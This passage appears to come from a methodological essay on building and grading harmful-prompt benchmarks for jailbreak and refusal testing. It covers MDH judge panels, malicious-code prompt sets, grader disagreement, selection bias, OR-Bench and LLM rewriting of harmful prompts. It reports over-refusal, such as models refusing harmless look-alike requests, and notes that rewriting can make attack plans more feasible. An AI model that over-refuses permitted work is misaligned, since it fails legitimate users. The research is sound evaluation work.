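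Harmless prompts also distort measurements of change. Suppose that 20 of the 100 prompts in a test set are harmless and the model always answers them. If an attack raises the share of harmful prompts the model answers from 10% to 60%, the measured share rises from 28% to 68%. The measured increase is 40 points instead of 50, and the share appears to grow by a factor of about two and a half instead of six.

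When a prompt is vague or nonsensical, the score depends on how the researcher grades an unclear answer. If the model asks what the user means, a grader that searches for refusal phrases will probably find none and record a failure, while one that looks for harmful content will record a success. Either result is little evidence of how the model would treat a clear request.

Zhang and colleagues sorted prompts that are unsuitable for measuring attacks into three groups. The first group is benign. The second, which they call non-triggering, includes prompts such as a question about whether a certain act is illegal, which have a harmless answer as well as a harmful one. The third, "non-obvious" harmful prompts, ask for something objectionable but do not reliably make a model refuse. Their examples come from datasets that other researchers had used to test attacks.

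### Cleaning prompts with several judges

Zhang and colleagues developed a procedure called MDH to find these prompts without reading whole datasets. It combines scores from several language models with human review. They first had to choose the models, because the candidates differed greatly in what they flagged on some subjects. For example, GPT-4o flagged 12% of SafeBench's adult-content prompts, while ByteDance's Doubao-lite-32k flagged 80%.

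They gave ten of the adult-content prompts to 36 models from ten providers. They kept eight models that detected more than 80% of them, added seven others for comparison, and tested all 15 on the seven SafeBench categories that contained mostly harmful prompts. From these they chose three commercial models: Doubao-lite-32k, abab6.5s-chat-pro and Grok 3. They also added three versions of Llama Guard, which detected fewer harmful prompts overall but did reasonably well on harmless questions about law, finance and health.

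MDH next discards every category in which the judges find that most prompts are benign. This step removed SafeBench's 150 prompts on legal, financial and health advice. It saves a great deal of work, but it also discards any harmful prompts in those categories.

Each judge then gives every remaining prompt a score from 0 (no malicious intent) to 10 (fully malicious), and MDH counts the scores in three rounds:

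1. If at least four of the six judges give a score of 8 or more, the prompt is harmful.
2. If at least two of the three commercial models give a score of 8 or more, the prompt is harmful.
3. If all six judges give a score of 2 or less, the prompt is safe.

A person reads whatever remains. These invented scores show how the rounds work:

| Commercial models | Llama Guard versions | Result |
|---|---|---|
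| 9, 8, 9 | 10, 0, 0 | harmful in round 1 |
| 9, 8, 4 | 0, 0, 0 | harmful in round 2 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | safe in round 3 |
| 9, 5, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | human review |

The commercial models have a separate round because the Llama Guard versions are too similar in design and training to count as independent judges.

To test MDH, the researchers labelled four datasets by hand and checked whether the procedure found the non-obvious prompts:

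| Dataset | Original size | Removed by category | Scored by all judges | Sent to human review | Non-obvious prompts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 500 | 150 | 350 | 15 | 7 of 7 |
| QuestionSet | 390 | 120 | 270 | 22 | 21 of 22 |
| JailbreakStudy | 40 | 5 | 35 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| BeaverTails | 700 | 200 | 500 | 41 | 22 of 23 |

Altogether, MDH found 53 of the 55 non-obvious prompts (96%), and a person had to read 81 of 1,155 prompts (7%). Zhang and colleagues summarise its performance as 95% accuracy with about 10% human involvement.

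In this "accuracy" figure, a prompt counts as found if the judges mark it safe or send it to a person, so a procedure that sent every prompt to a person would score 100%. The result is still impressive because people had to read so few prompts. A random 7% of the prompts would contain only about four of the 55 non-obvious ones. But with so few non-obvious prompts, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 88% to 99%. The rate also leaves out the opposite mistake, in which all six judges mark a plainly harmful prompt as safe.

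The researchers chose the judges partly by their performance on SafeBench, so the perfect result on that dataset is weak evidence. The other three datasets are a fairer test, and MDH did about as well on them.

A larger concern is that the voting rule is too lenient about harmful labels, which are the ones a test most needs to be correct. Votes from two commercial models are enough to label a prompt harmful without human review, while a safe label requires all six judges to agree. This did little damage in the four datasets, perhaps because MDH had already removed the categories that contained most of the harmless prompts. User logs would have harmless prompts in every category, so someone using MDH on them should probably require more votes for a harmful label and accept more human review.

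### A review of thirteen malicious-code sets

Röttger and colleagues left out datasets for models that write code. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen sets of prompts that test whether these models refuse to write malicious software.

Two reviewers searched five academic databases and search engines in May 2026, then followed the references in the papers they found. They screened titles and abstracts independently, read the remaining papers in full, and recorded the same details about each prompt set, such as its size, its sources and how its makers checked the labels. They excluded sets that test whether a model's code contains accidental security flaws, because those start from ordinary programming requests. Of the roughly 190 references they followed, 24 led back to sets already on their list, which suggests they had found most of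 the literature. They still missed one set, ASTRA, until its lead author wrote to them.

The thirteen sets were built using seven methods. The most common was to write some prompts by hand and expand them with templates. MCGTest used a less common method. Its prompts are based on a study of 21,959 repositories of malicious code on GitHub, which ties the test to software that people have actually written.

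None of the thirteen sets came with a measure of agreement between independent annotators, such as Fleiss' kappa, for its refusal labels. For some sets, only the authors assigned the labels. For others, the labels came from the source of the material, a classifier, or the recorded results of running the code.

The omission is less damaging for sets such as RedCode, which runs a model's code in an isolated environment and checks the effect. That leaves less room for opinion than judging intent. Young and Moody also use "refusal labels" to mean both whether a prompt deserves a refusal and whether an answer is a refusal. These need separate checks, because agreement on which answers are refusals would not show that the prompts belong in the test.

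Their further claim that no set provides a human baseline for checking model judges seems too strong. They themselves report that JailbreakBench includes 300 human judgements for this purpose. For MalwareBench, three experts labelled 300 answers, and GPT-4o agreed with them about 80% of the time.

Young and Moody recommend having models from several companies label the prompts and reporting how well the models agree. They had done this in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), which collects 1,554 prompts from four older sets. Five models labeled each prompt as asking either for working malicious software or only for knowledge about it, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.88.

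That is very high agreement, but the question was fairly easy. A prompt's wording usually makes clear whether it asks for code, but often not whether it is harmful. The panel also included no people. Young and Moody cite a study by Movva and colleagues in which GPT-4's safety ratings correlated at only 0.59 with human ratings.

### Why refusal rates are not comparable

A researcher who reports that a model refuses 80% of harmful requests has measured this on one set of prompts, but usually means the claim to apply more widely. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats such figures as estimates, just as a survival rate in a medical trial is an estimate for a larger group of patients. The paper discusses the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer, but the same reasoning applies to refusal rates.

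In their account, the prompts represent a wider distribution of harmful requests, and the grader represents a definition of what counts as harmful. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and each test measures its quantity accurately. Researchers who compare refusal rates from tests with different kinds of prompts make a mistake similar to comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Adding more patients to the trial would not make those survival rates comparable.

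RMCBench, one of the thirteen code sets, shows how much the mix of prompts can affect the overall refusal rate. Across 11 models, the average refusal rate was 40% when the prompt described the malicious program in words and 12% when it supplied code to complete or change. The overall rate was 29%, which implies that about 60% of the prompts were of the first kind. If the proportions were reversed, the same models would have an overall rate of about 23%.

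Young and Moody report that, in an unpublished experiment of theirs, 13 coding models refused nearly all requests for harmful knowledge but refused requests for the corresponding code 4.5 to 72 percentage points less often, depending on the model. Only 129 of AdvBench's 520 prompts ask for working code, so a coding model could do well on AdvBench and poorly on a set that consists entirely of such requests.

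Refusal is the wrong response to the prompts in one of the thirteen sets. Scam2Prompt collected 1,559 ordinary-looking programming requests that led models to write code containing links to scam websites. A good model should write the code without the link, since refusing would fail an innocent user. Averaging the results on this set with those on the others would combine two opposite standards of good behaviour.

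The choice of grader can change the result even when the prompts and answers stay the same. Wan and colleagues gave eight automated evaluators the same 1,040 answers to AdvBench prompts, half from Meta's Llama 2 and half from Llama 3, both under attack. One of the researchers also labelled every answer by hand and found that both models gave harmful answers at about the same rate, 4.2% and 5.0%.

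| Evaluator | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Llama 3 looked like the safer model when answers were scored with the HarmBench classifier, but the less safe one when they were scored with OpenAI's moderation service. Only the difference found with the moderation service was statistically significant, and much of it was error, because the service flagged 32 answers from Llama 3 that the phrase search identified as refusals, mostly of requests about weapons. The HarmBench classifier missed harmful answers mainly on misinformation, where a reader has to decide whether an invented news story could fool anyone.

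The eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers but disagreed on 39 of the 48 that the researcher had labelled harmful. These labels come from one person, so they are a consistent point of comparison but may not be correct.

Readers of many papers cannot judge which evaluator fits the claim. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or used an existing model to classify harm. Wan and colleagues recommend stating the definition, checking the evaluator against a small labelled sample, and reporting results from more than one evaluator.

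Even a well-graded test may sample the wrong kinds of requests. Röttger and colleagues found that 113 of the 144 datasets they reviewed were only in English. They also point out that tests built around determined attackers measure little of the harm to vulnerable people that involves no malicious intent.

### Testing a filter on prompts it selected

Researchers often use a classifier to collect test prompts, and the resulting test favours that classifier. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 harmful prompts and filter A flags 700 of them. If those 700 become the test, A will flag them all again and score 100% recall, although its true recall is 70%.

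Other filters score higher or lower depending on how closely they resemble A. Filter B flags 650 of the 700 prompts and 20 of the other 300. Filter C flags 500 of the 700 and 250 of the other 300.

| Filter | Recall on the test | True recall |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 70% |
| B | 93% | 67% |
| C | 71% | 75% |

C has the best true recall but comes last on the test, because the test contains none of the 300 prompts that A missed. Human review of the 700 would not correct this, because reviewers could remove any harmless prompts that A had flagged but would never see the harmful ones it missed.

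Selecting prompts with two different filters reduces the bias. A test that includes every harmful prompt flagged by either A or C has 950 prompts. Recall on it is 74% for A and 79% for C, which is close to their true recall and ranks them correctly. The test still omits the 50 harmful prompts that neither filter flagged, so it would not measure how well another filter catches them.

A better correction is to sample the unflagged prompts. Suppose the researcher adds a random fifth (60) of the 300 harmful prompts that A missed and counts each one five times. If B flags four of the 60, its estimated recall is (650 + 4 × 5) ÷ 1,000, or 67%, which is correct. Like any estimate of recall, this can take a lot of work, because people may have to read thousands of unflagged prompts to find 60 harmful ones.

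The same bias appears when researchers select prompts by how models respond. Scam2Prompt contains 1,559 prompts that led all four models used in its construction to produce malicious code, so those models did badly because of how the prompts were chosen. Scam2Prompt also tested seven newer models, and Young and Moody give rates of malicious code from 12.7% to 43.8% for this wider group. The lower rates are not evidence that newer models are safer, because nobody had selected the prompts to defeat them.

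MDH may introduce a milder form of the bias. Three of its six judges are versions of Llama Guard, so the datasets it cleaned are not ideal for comparing Llama Guard with other guard models.

### Overt cue words

Critics often say that prompt sets make the harm too obvious. Many prompts contain strongly negative words or state a criminal purpose outright, while people who want help with a crime often have reason to be less explicit. A model that has learned to react to those words may refuse nearly every prompt in the test and still answer similar requests in more neutral language. XSTest measures the opposite error, in which a model refuses harmless requests.

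The way researchers collect harmful prompts encourages obviously harmful wording. Someone who has to write 50 clearly harmful requests will naturally use words that make the harm plain, and a language model given the same task is likely to as well. A classifier that relies on such words will then select the prompts that contain them.

CIRCLE, another of the thirteen code sets, provides some evidence that wording matters. It contains requests for programs that would exhaust a computer's resources, some openly malicious and others phrased so that they could be innocent. Young and Moody report that models refused the second kind much less often. This difference may be partly justified, because requests phrased that way are sometimes innocent. To show that a model is reacting only to wording, a researcher would need pairs of prompts that human judges consider equally harmful.

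Similarly worded prompts also provide less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. MalwareBench applies 11 variations to 320 original requests to produce 3,520 prompts. If a model responds the same way to every variation of a request, the test is only as precise as one with 320 prompts. With a refusal rate of 90%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points for 100 unrelated prompts, but it could be as high as 13 if the 100 prompts are five versions each of 20 requests.

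Obviously harmful prompts are still useful because a model that helps with a plainly stated crime has clearly failed, and graders are less likely to disagree about whether it should have refused. This is why Zhang and colleagues wanted a set of explicitly harmful prompts for measuring attacks. After cleaning the four datasets, they rewrote 285 of the remaining 1,155 prompts by hand. They said they did this to make non-obvious prompts explicitly harmful, but they had counted only 55 non-obvious prompts, so they probably rewrote others for different reasons.

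Rewriting or removing prompts whose harm is not obvious makes a test easier to grade, but the test then can't measure whether a model recognises harmful requests that contain no obviously harmful words. A researcher could instead keep the original prompts as a separate group and report a second refusal rate for them.

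## Rewriting harmful prompts, step by step

Wahréus and colleagues built CySecBench because they found existing prompts too open-ended to grade consistently. They used language models to write narrower requests, filter them and rewrite those that remained.

### The steps behind CySecBench

The set's 657 attack terms fell into ten categories. For each term, the researchers instructed GPT-3.5-turbo to write 50 questions or commands with a narrow range of possible answers. If it always produced 50, they started with 32,850 prompts.

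Some of these were harmless, so the first filter was a list of words and phrases typical of harmless prompts. The researchers removed every prompt that contained one, looked through the rest for harmless wording that the list had missed, and added it to the list. They ran the filter 20 times in all, which left 19,512 prompts. If there were 32,850 at the start, the keyword list removed about 41% of them, nearly twice as many as the language models removed later. Such a list can also remove harmful requests, because someone who wants to get past a security measure will probably mention it, just as someone who wants to install it would.

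The remaining prompts went through three more steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, decided whether the prompt asked for help with malicious activity. The program dropped any prompt that did not.
2. GPT-4o, a stronger model, rewrote the prompt to make it clear and coherent. It could add, remove or change details, but had an instruction to keep the malicious purpose.
3. GPT-4o-mini applied the first check again, this time to the rewritten prompt. The program saved only the prompts that passed.

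Of the 19,512 prompts, 12,662 (65%) remained. The model stage cost $8.32, or one cent for every 23 prompts. A person spending a minute on each prompt would have needed about 325 hours to read them all.

The rewriting step was mainly meant to repair prompts that made no sense. For example, one generated prompt treated a denial-of-service attack as a way to break into a system, but such an attack only overloads a service so that nobody can use it. The prompt therefore has no correct answer for a grader to compare a model's answer with.

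GPT-4o could repair a prompt like this by keeping the goal and substituting a method that might achieve it, or by keeping the method and changing the goal to disruption. The results are different requests, but both are coherent. Either would pass the final check, because GPT-4o-mini is given only the rewritten prompt and cannot compare it with the original.

### What the checks leave unmeasured

The only human check came at the end, when the researchers read 50 randomly chosen prompts from each category, 500 in total, and judged 29 of them (5.8%) to be harmless or nonsensical. This suggests a precision of about 94%, though with sampling error alone, the true share of unsuitable prompts could be between 4% and 8%. The categories range from 741 to 2,130 prompts, so equal samples also give the small categories more weight in the result than they have in the full set.

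The 5.8% includes both harmless prompts, which the checks for malice should have removed, and nonsensical ones, which the rewriting should have fixed. The researchers did not report how many prompts were nonsensical before GPT-4o rewrote them. The rewriting worked very well if the share was 30%, but achieved almost nothing if it was 7%.

Nobody reviewed the 6,850 prompts that the model stage discarded, so its recall, the share of harmful requests it kept, is unknown. If the human sample is representative, about 11,900 of the prompts it kept are suitable. Recall was then about 95% if a tenth of the discarded prompts were also harmful requests, and about 78% if half were. Because 12,662 prompts remain, low recall would matter mainly if GPT-4o-mini tended to reject requests in neutral language.

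The second check adds less than an independent check would, because it uses the same model and question as the first. Suppose that 1,000 harmless prompts enter, the first check wrongly passes 100 of them as harmful, and the rewriting leaves their purpose unchanged. If the second check made independent errors at the same rate, only ten would remain. But if GPT-4o-mini passed the 100 prompts because of an alarming technical term, and GPT-4o kept that term when rewriting them, all 100 could pass again.

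Rewriting can also hide the first check's mistakes. GPT-4o is instructed to preserve a prompt's malicious purpose, so it may add one when it receives a harmless prompt by mistake. The second check would then correctly pass the result. Precision would improve, but only because the process had turned a harmless question into a harmful prompt.

A different model would be less likely to repeat the first one's errors. Adding a second question about whether the prompt makes sense would also help, because that was the reason for rewriting it and neither check covers it.

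### Rewording a question without changing its answer

Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *TOKEN BUNCHER*, were developing a defence against people who fine-tune a model for harmful purposes. They rewrote prompts to test whether a model would correctly answer openly malicious questions that require expert knowledge. The WMDP questions require such knowledge, but most of them read like ordinary exam questions that a student or a safety officer might ask.

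The researchers used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to make a new version called WMDP-evil. They first had the model describe a practical use for the knowledge in each question, then rewrite the question so that the person asking wanted the knowledge for a malicious purpose. The factual answer was supposed to stay the same. In some of the new questions, the person asking still sounded only curious, so they had the model rewrite them again, using the categories of harm in OpenAI's moderation service as a guide. They then ran the questions through that service and discarded any it did not flag.

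In describing this process, Feng and colleagues don't give the size of the finished set or mention any human check of the questions. A check would be worthwhile because changing the purpose of a question can change its answer. In one of the examples they gave the model, a question about the most secure encryption for an office network became a question about staying undetected on someone else's network. Encryption hides what a message contains, but not the fact that someone is sending it, so the original answer does not quite fit the new question.

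Three untampered safety-trained models scored between 14.6% and 16.5% on WMDP-evil, below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because refusals count as wrong answers. A model that refused three-quarters of the questions and answered 60% of the others correctly would score 15%. If its score later rose to 40%, it might have learned more, or it might only be refusing less. Testing the same model on the original questions would help distinguish the two explanations, since most models will answer those.

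The last filtering step also makes the set a poor test of OpenAI's moderation service, which selected every question in it.

### Clarity, overtness and feasibility

These two projects changed different properties of a prompt. Clarity is how easily a reader can tell what the prompt asks for. Overtness is how plainly the prompt shows a harmful purpose. Feasibility is whether the thing requested could work, and it goes together with specificity, the amount of relevant detail in the request. A badly written question about removing a bicycle lock shows how a rewriter could change each of them:

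| Property | Change to the prompt | Likely effect on a complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Corrects the wording, so that the question is plainly about removing a lock | Much the same advice |
| Overtness | States that the bicycle belongs to someone else | The same advice, though a model is more likely to refuse |
| Feasibility or specificity | Names the type of lock, or replaces a method that would fail with one that works | More useful advice |

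Only the last kind of change, replacing a method that cannot work with one that can, necessarily makes the prompt more dangerous. It improves the plan itself, and a person who reads the new prompt may learn something from it even if no model ever answers it. Correcting the grammar or adding an admission of a crime leaves the plan no better, and a capable model could probably have understood the ungrammatical request anyway.

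The boundaries between these properties are not always clear. The nonsensical prompt about denial of service was readable but described an unworkable plan, so repairing it meant changing its feasibility rather than its clarity. A rewrite meant to make a prompt more overt can also make it more specific by accident. To give a question a malicious purpose, DeepSeek-V3 had to invent a situation in which someone would misuse the answer, and a model could describe that situation in enough detail to suggest a workable plan.

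WMDP-evil mainly changes the overtness of prompts. The researchers who cleaned their datasets with MDH and then rewrote 285 prompts by hand also mainly changed overtness. CySecBench's process could change all three properties at once, because GPT-4o was free to alter a request's details while clarifying it.

Changing several properties of a prompt at once makes test results hard to interpret. Suppose a model refuses 60% of a set of prompts before rewriting and 90% afterwards. The increase may be due to clearer wording, more openly criminal language, or more dangerous requests. A researcher could find out which by making a separate version of each prompt for each change and comparing the refusal rates.

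The automatic checks in both projects respond mostly to how openly harmful a prompt is. GPT-4o-mini checked for a malicious purpose, and OpenAI's moderation service checked for content in its harm categories. Neither tested whether the prompt was coherent or whether its plan would work.

### Making harmful prompts harmless

A defusing rewrite has to change the purpose of a prompt as well as its wording. If a rewriter removes only the alarming words, the prompt is still harmful and a classifier is more likely to miss it. Testers most often use defusing rewrites to measure over-refusal, a model's tendency to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

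XSTest measures this with 250 handwritten prompts, but by 2025 newer models could answer nearly all of them. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) built *OR-Bench* as a larger and harder test that they could update automatically. They had a language model write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, then rewrite each one as five harmless prompts. Of the roughly 100,000 candidates, 80,000 passed their checks. They also published a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts, and a separate set of 600 harmful prompts so that a model could not do well by answering everything.

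The first rewrites were too easy. The model often moved the crime into a film or a game, or added a word such as "legal" or "safe" to a harmful request. A model under test could then pass by noticing the added word. Cui and colleagues changed the instructions to forbid both kinds of rewrite and added five examples of good ones. These changes made the results more varied, but several of the harmless prompts in the paper still contain the word "legal".

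#### The panel of judges

Some rewrites were still harmful, so GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged each one. Each model had to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, and the majority decided. The researchers noticed that the judges sometimes flagged a harmless prompt because of a single word, so they had a small model with few safety restrictions answer the flagged prompts. If the judges found the answer safe, the prompt went into the harmless set.

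This second chance corrects some false positives, but it also changes the definition of a harmless prompt. A small model may answer a harmful prompt safely because it misinterprets the prompt or lacks the information needed to help. A more capable model might give a dangerous answer to the same prompt.

The researchers compared the panel with people on 100 rewritten prompts. Three contractors, one of the paper's authors and the panel each labelled every prompt, and the majority of these five labels counted as correct:

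| | Harmless prompts labelled correctly | Harmful prompts labelled correctly | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 72–77% | 68–80% | 71–78% |
| Author | 95% | 92% | 94% |
| Panel of models | 96% | 84% | 93% |

Cui and colleagues concluded that the panel was nearly as good as an expert and better than the contractors. They thought the contractors lacked the knowledge to judge some prompts. For example, the contractors objected to a question about controversial ways to get rich quickly, which has harmless answers such as day trading. But the panel and the author each helped decide which labels were correct, so the comparison overstates the accuracy of both. The contractors all agreed on only 43% of the prompts, perhaps because the instructions were unclear rather than because the contractors were careless.

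The most important figure for a harmless set is the share of harmful prompts that the panel lets through. The percentages imply that 25 of the 100 prompts were harmful and that the panel let four of them through. With so few examples, the true rate could be from about 6% to 35%.

Cui and colleagues estimate that 1.8% of the prompts in the finished set are harmful. Their calculation assumes that 10% of the rewrites were harmful before the panel saw them:

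share still harmful = (10% × 16%) ÷ (10% × 16% + 90% × 96%) = 1.8%

That would be about 1,450 of the 80,000 prompts. But 25% of the prompts in their own sample were harmful. If that sample is typical of the rewrites, the same formula gives 5.3%, or about 4,200 prompts. A model that correctly refused those prompts would lose marks for over-refusal.

The researchers checked the hard subset more thoroughly. Two experts read all 1,319 prompts it then contained, and 38 (2.9%) were flagged by at least one of them. After reviewing these, the researchers considered only about nine truly debatable, and kept them all. They report that the experts agreed on more than 97% of the prompts, but the experts would still have agreed on 97.1% if they had never flagged the same prompt. The result suggests that harmful prompts are rare in the subset, but it doesn't show that the experts agreed on which ones were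 harmful.

#### Effects of the choice of judges

The researchers also tried Claude 3 Opus as a judge, but dropped it because it labelled many more prompts harmful. It agreed with Llama 3 on 56% of prompts and with Gemini on 53%, whereas GPT-4 Turbo agreed with each of those two on more than 80%. Excluding the strictest judge may have been reasonable, but it also settled a policy disagreement about what counts as harmful. One disputed prompt asked for morally doubtful but legal ways to make money, and developers could reasonably disagree about whether a model should answer it.

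This choice affects how each developer's models appear in the results. Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of the hard subset, partly because the panel had labelled as harmless some prompts of a type that Claude treated as harmful. But models also sometimes refuse prompts that they label as harmless. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the three judges, refused 88% of the same prompts.

The hard subset also exaggerates how often models refuse harmless requests, because it contains only prompts that at least three large models had refused. Refusal rates on the full set are much lower:

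| | Full set | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.2% | 37.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024 version) | 0.9% | 12.7% |
| Mistral Large | 1.4% | 9.7% |

Among the 32 models in the study, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89). Most of these models seem to have become safer partly by becoming more cautious in general.

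### Pairs with opposite purposes

OR-Bench compares averages over two separate sets, so its harmless and harmful prompts may differ in topic or style. Pairing each harmful prompt with its own harmless rewrite controls for this. In *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used such pairs in MM-SafetyBench++, a test for models that accept images as well as text. They took harmful questions in six categories from an older test and had GPT-5 reverse the purpose of each one with as few changes as possible. A question about evading tax became one about reducing a tax bill lawfully. An image model then drew a realistic scene for each question.

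The test combines the share of harmful questions that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers. Like F1, the result is a harmonic mean, so it is low if either share is low:

combined score = 2 × refusal rate × answer rate ÷ (refusal rate + answer rate)

These are some of the results for questions about illegal activity:

| | Harmful questions refused | Harmless questions answered | Combined score |
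|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 85.6% | 100% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.9% | 96.9% | 76.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4.1% | 100% | 7.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B with extra safety training | 100% | 3.1% | 6.0% |

LLaVA is a small open model that can read images. After the extra safety training, it refused almost every question, including all the harmful ones. A test without the harmless question in each pair would have ranked it above GPT-5 mini.

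The harmless questions may still be too easy. Apart from the LLaVA models with extra safety training, nearly every model answered more than 95% of those about illegal activity, possibly because the rewrites are obviously harmless. The tax question contains the word "legal", the kind of cue that Cui and colleagues tried to keep out of OR-Bench. A pair with such a cue can expose a model that refuses everything, but it is a weaker test of whether a model can infer someone's purpose from context. GPT-5 mini also graded the answers, including its own, so small differences between its scores and those of other models should not carry much weight.

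Researchers can also use defusing rewrites to keep topics similar across the conditions of an experiment. For *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) needed example conversations in which an assistant helps with either a harmful or a harmless request. They took harmful requests from the RedTeam-2K collection and had GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, write harmless versions of them. This made a difference in topic a less likely explanation if the two kinds of conversation affected a model differently.

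Dai and Patel used these rewrites only for a supplementary comparison, along with harmless prompts from OR-Bench. Their main experiments used everyday requests from a general collection of conversations, which are easier to obtain and less likely to contain failed rewrites. But everyday requests differ from harmful ones in subject, vocabulary and style as well as in purpose, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of purpose.

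### When the rewriter refuses

Most commercial language models have been trained to refuse harmful requests, and an instruction to improve a harmful prompt can look like one. Random refusals would only make the dataset smaller, but the model will probably refuse the most serious or explicit prompts more often, leaving them underrepresented.

Suppose that a researcher wants to rewrite 1,000 prompts, 200 of them severe, and that the rewriter refuses 5% of the milder prompts and 60% of the severe ones:

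| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Milder prompts | 800 | 760 |
| Severe prompts | 200 | 80 |
| Share that is severe | 20% | 9.5% |

If a model refuses 70% of the milder prompts and 95% of the severe ones, its overall refusal rate is 75% on the original mix and about 72% on the new one. The difference is small, but only 80 severe prompts remain to test the model on the requests that matter most. The margin of error for that group grows from about 3 percentage points to nearly 5. If the refusals to rewrite fall mostly on one subject, such as weapons, the test may hardly cover it.

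The researcher can correct the overall rate by counting each surviving severe prompt two and a half times, since two in five survived. This works only if the surviving prompts resemble the ones the rewriter refused. They often won't, because the rewriter probably refused the worst prompts even within the severe group.

Refusals can also go unnoticed. In a process like CySecBench's, the program treats whatever GPT-4o returns as the rewritten prompt. If GPT-4o returns an apology, the second check will probably classify it as not malicious and the program will drop the item. Some of the 6,850 discarded prompts could therefore be harmful requests that GPT-4o refused to rewrite. Wahréus and colleagues do not report the number of refusals, but they found that a newer model often returned policy errors when they tried it as the rewriter.

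A rewriter may also comply but make the prompt milder, for example by turning a request for instructions into a question about how such crimes happen. The change is harder to detect than a refusal because the output looks like a normal prompt. Comparing a sample of originals with their rewrites would reveal it, as would counting the prompts in each category before and after rewriting.

Researchers can avoid refusals by using a model that rarely refuses. Cui and colleagues chose Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model with few safety restrictions, because models such as GPT-4 would not write the initial harmful prompts. They also used it to rewrite those prompts as harmless ones. Companies that train their own models can use a helpful-only version, as Anthropic's researchers did when they generated examples for their constitutional classifiers. Dai and Patel needed full answers to harmful requests,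 so they used a model whose tendency to refuse had been removed after training.

Defusing does not always require such a model. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B are both trained to refuse harmful requests, yet one wrote the harmless halves of MM-SafetyBench++ and the other defused the prompts from RedTeam-2K. A safety-trained model accepts an instruction to make a prompt harmless more readily than an instruction to make it more effective. It may still refuse to rewrite some of the original prompts, so researchers need to count refusals in either case.

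Using a less restricted model also has drawbacks. Researchers outside the companies that train the strongest models usually have to use open-weight models, which may be less capable and so make more mistakes in technical prompts. A model that rarely refuses also gives no warning when a rewrite has gone too far. Cui and colleagues needed a separate panel of judges for that reason, and it still let through four of the 25 harmful prompts in their test.

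## How rewriting and filtering can increase the danger

While building CySecBench, Wahréus and colleagues also tried a stronger rewriter on 200 prompts: o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The trial cost $32.87, or about 16 cents per prompt, nearly 400 times as much as the model stage of the main pipeline. Rewriting the whole set would have cost about $2,100 at that price, so the researchers decided to wait until such models became cheaper.

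In one published example, the original prompt was about a type of attack on industrial equipment. The model described this attack as impractical against such equipment and rewrote the prompt to cover a different route to the same target, which it called more feasible. The new prompt is a better test, but it also contains a better plan for an attack.

The model's explanation may be more useful than the prompt to someone who had considered the original plan, because they would learn from it why the plan would fail and what to try instead. A pipeline that saves the rewriter's reasons along with its output therefore stores corrections to flawed plans.

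The example shows that a language model can make the attack in a harmful prompt more feasible while clarifying the prompt, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The researchers chose it to illustrate better prompts, and they describe the model's changes as generally minor. The claim that the new route is more feasible also comes from the model and could be wrong. Even if it is right, the rewritten prompt is still a question and gives no instructions for the attack.

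### A floor without a ceiling

CySecBench's final check labels each rewritten prompt as malicious or not, and both versions of the industrial prompt would presumably pass as malicious. The check can remove rewrites that have become too mild but not ones that have become too dangerous, because it gives workable and unworkable plans the same label.

A check of this kind can raise the average hazard even if the rewriter has no tendency to make prompts more dangerous. Suppose experts rate hazard from 0 to 10 and every prompt starts at 5. Each rewrite is equally likely to lower the hazard by one point, leave it unchanged or raise it by one point, and the check drops any prompt that falls below 5. After one round, a third of the prompts are gone and the rest are split evenly between 5 and 6, so the mean is 5.5. In the second round, a prompt at 6 can lose a point and still pass. Of every five prompts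 that survive both rounds, two are at 5, two at 6 and one at 7, so the mean is 5.8.

| Rounds of rewriting | Prompts kept | Mean hazard | Share of kept prompts at 7 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.0 | 0% |
| 1 | 67% | 5.5 | 0% |
| 2 | 56% | 5.8 | 20% |
| 3 | 48% | 6.1 | 31% |
| 10 | 29% | 7.4 | 66% |

The hazard rises in this example without anyone intending it. The rewriter's changes average zero, so the whole increase comes from dropping the prompts that became milder. Returning those prompts to their previous version instead slows the increase but does not stop it, with the mean hazard reaching 5.3 after one round and 5.6 after two.

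The example simplifies real pipelines in two ways. First, CySecBench's check removes prompts that score too low on malicious purpose, not on hazard, so it raises the mean hazard only to the extent that more malicious prompts also tend to be more hazardous. Second, real rewriters are not neutral. CySecBench's main rewriter was instructed to produce technically valid prompts, which favours plans that work. If a rewriter raised the hazard by one point half the time, left it unchanged a third of the time and lowered it by one point a sixth of the time, the mean would rise by a third of a point per round even without a check.

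CySecBench's main pipeline rewrote each prompt only once. A project that repeats the rewriting falls further down the table, as does one that starts with prompts another team has already enhanced. The second case could easily go unnoticed because safety datasets often include data from older ones.

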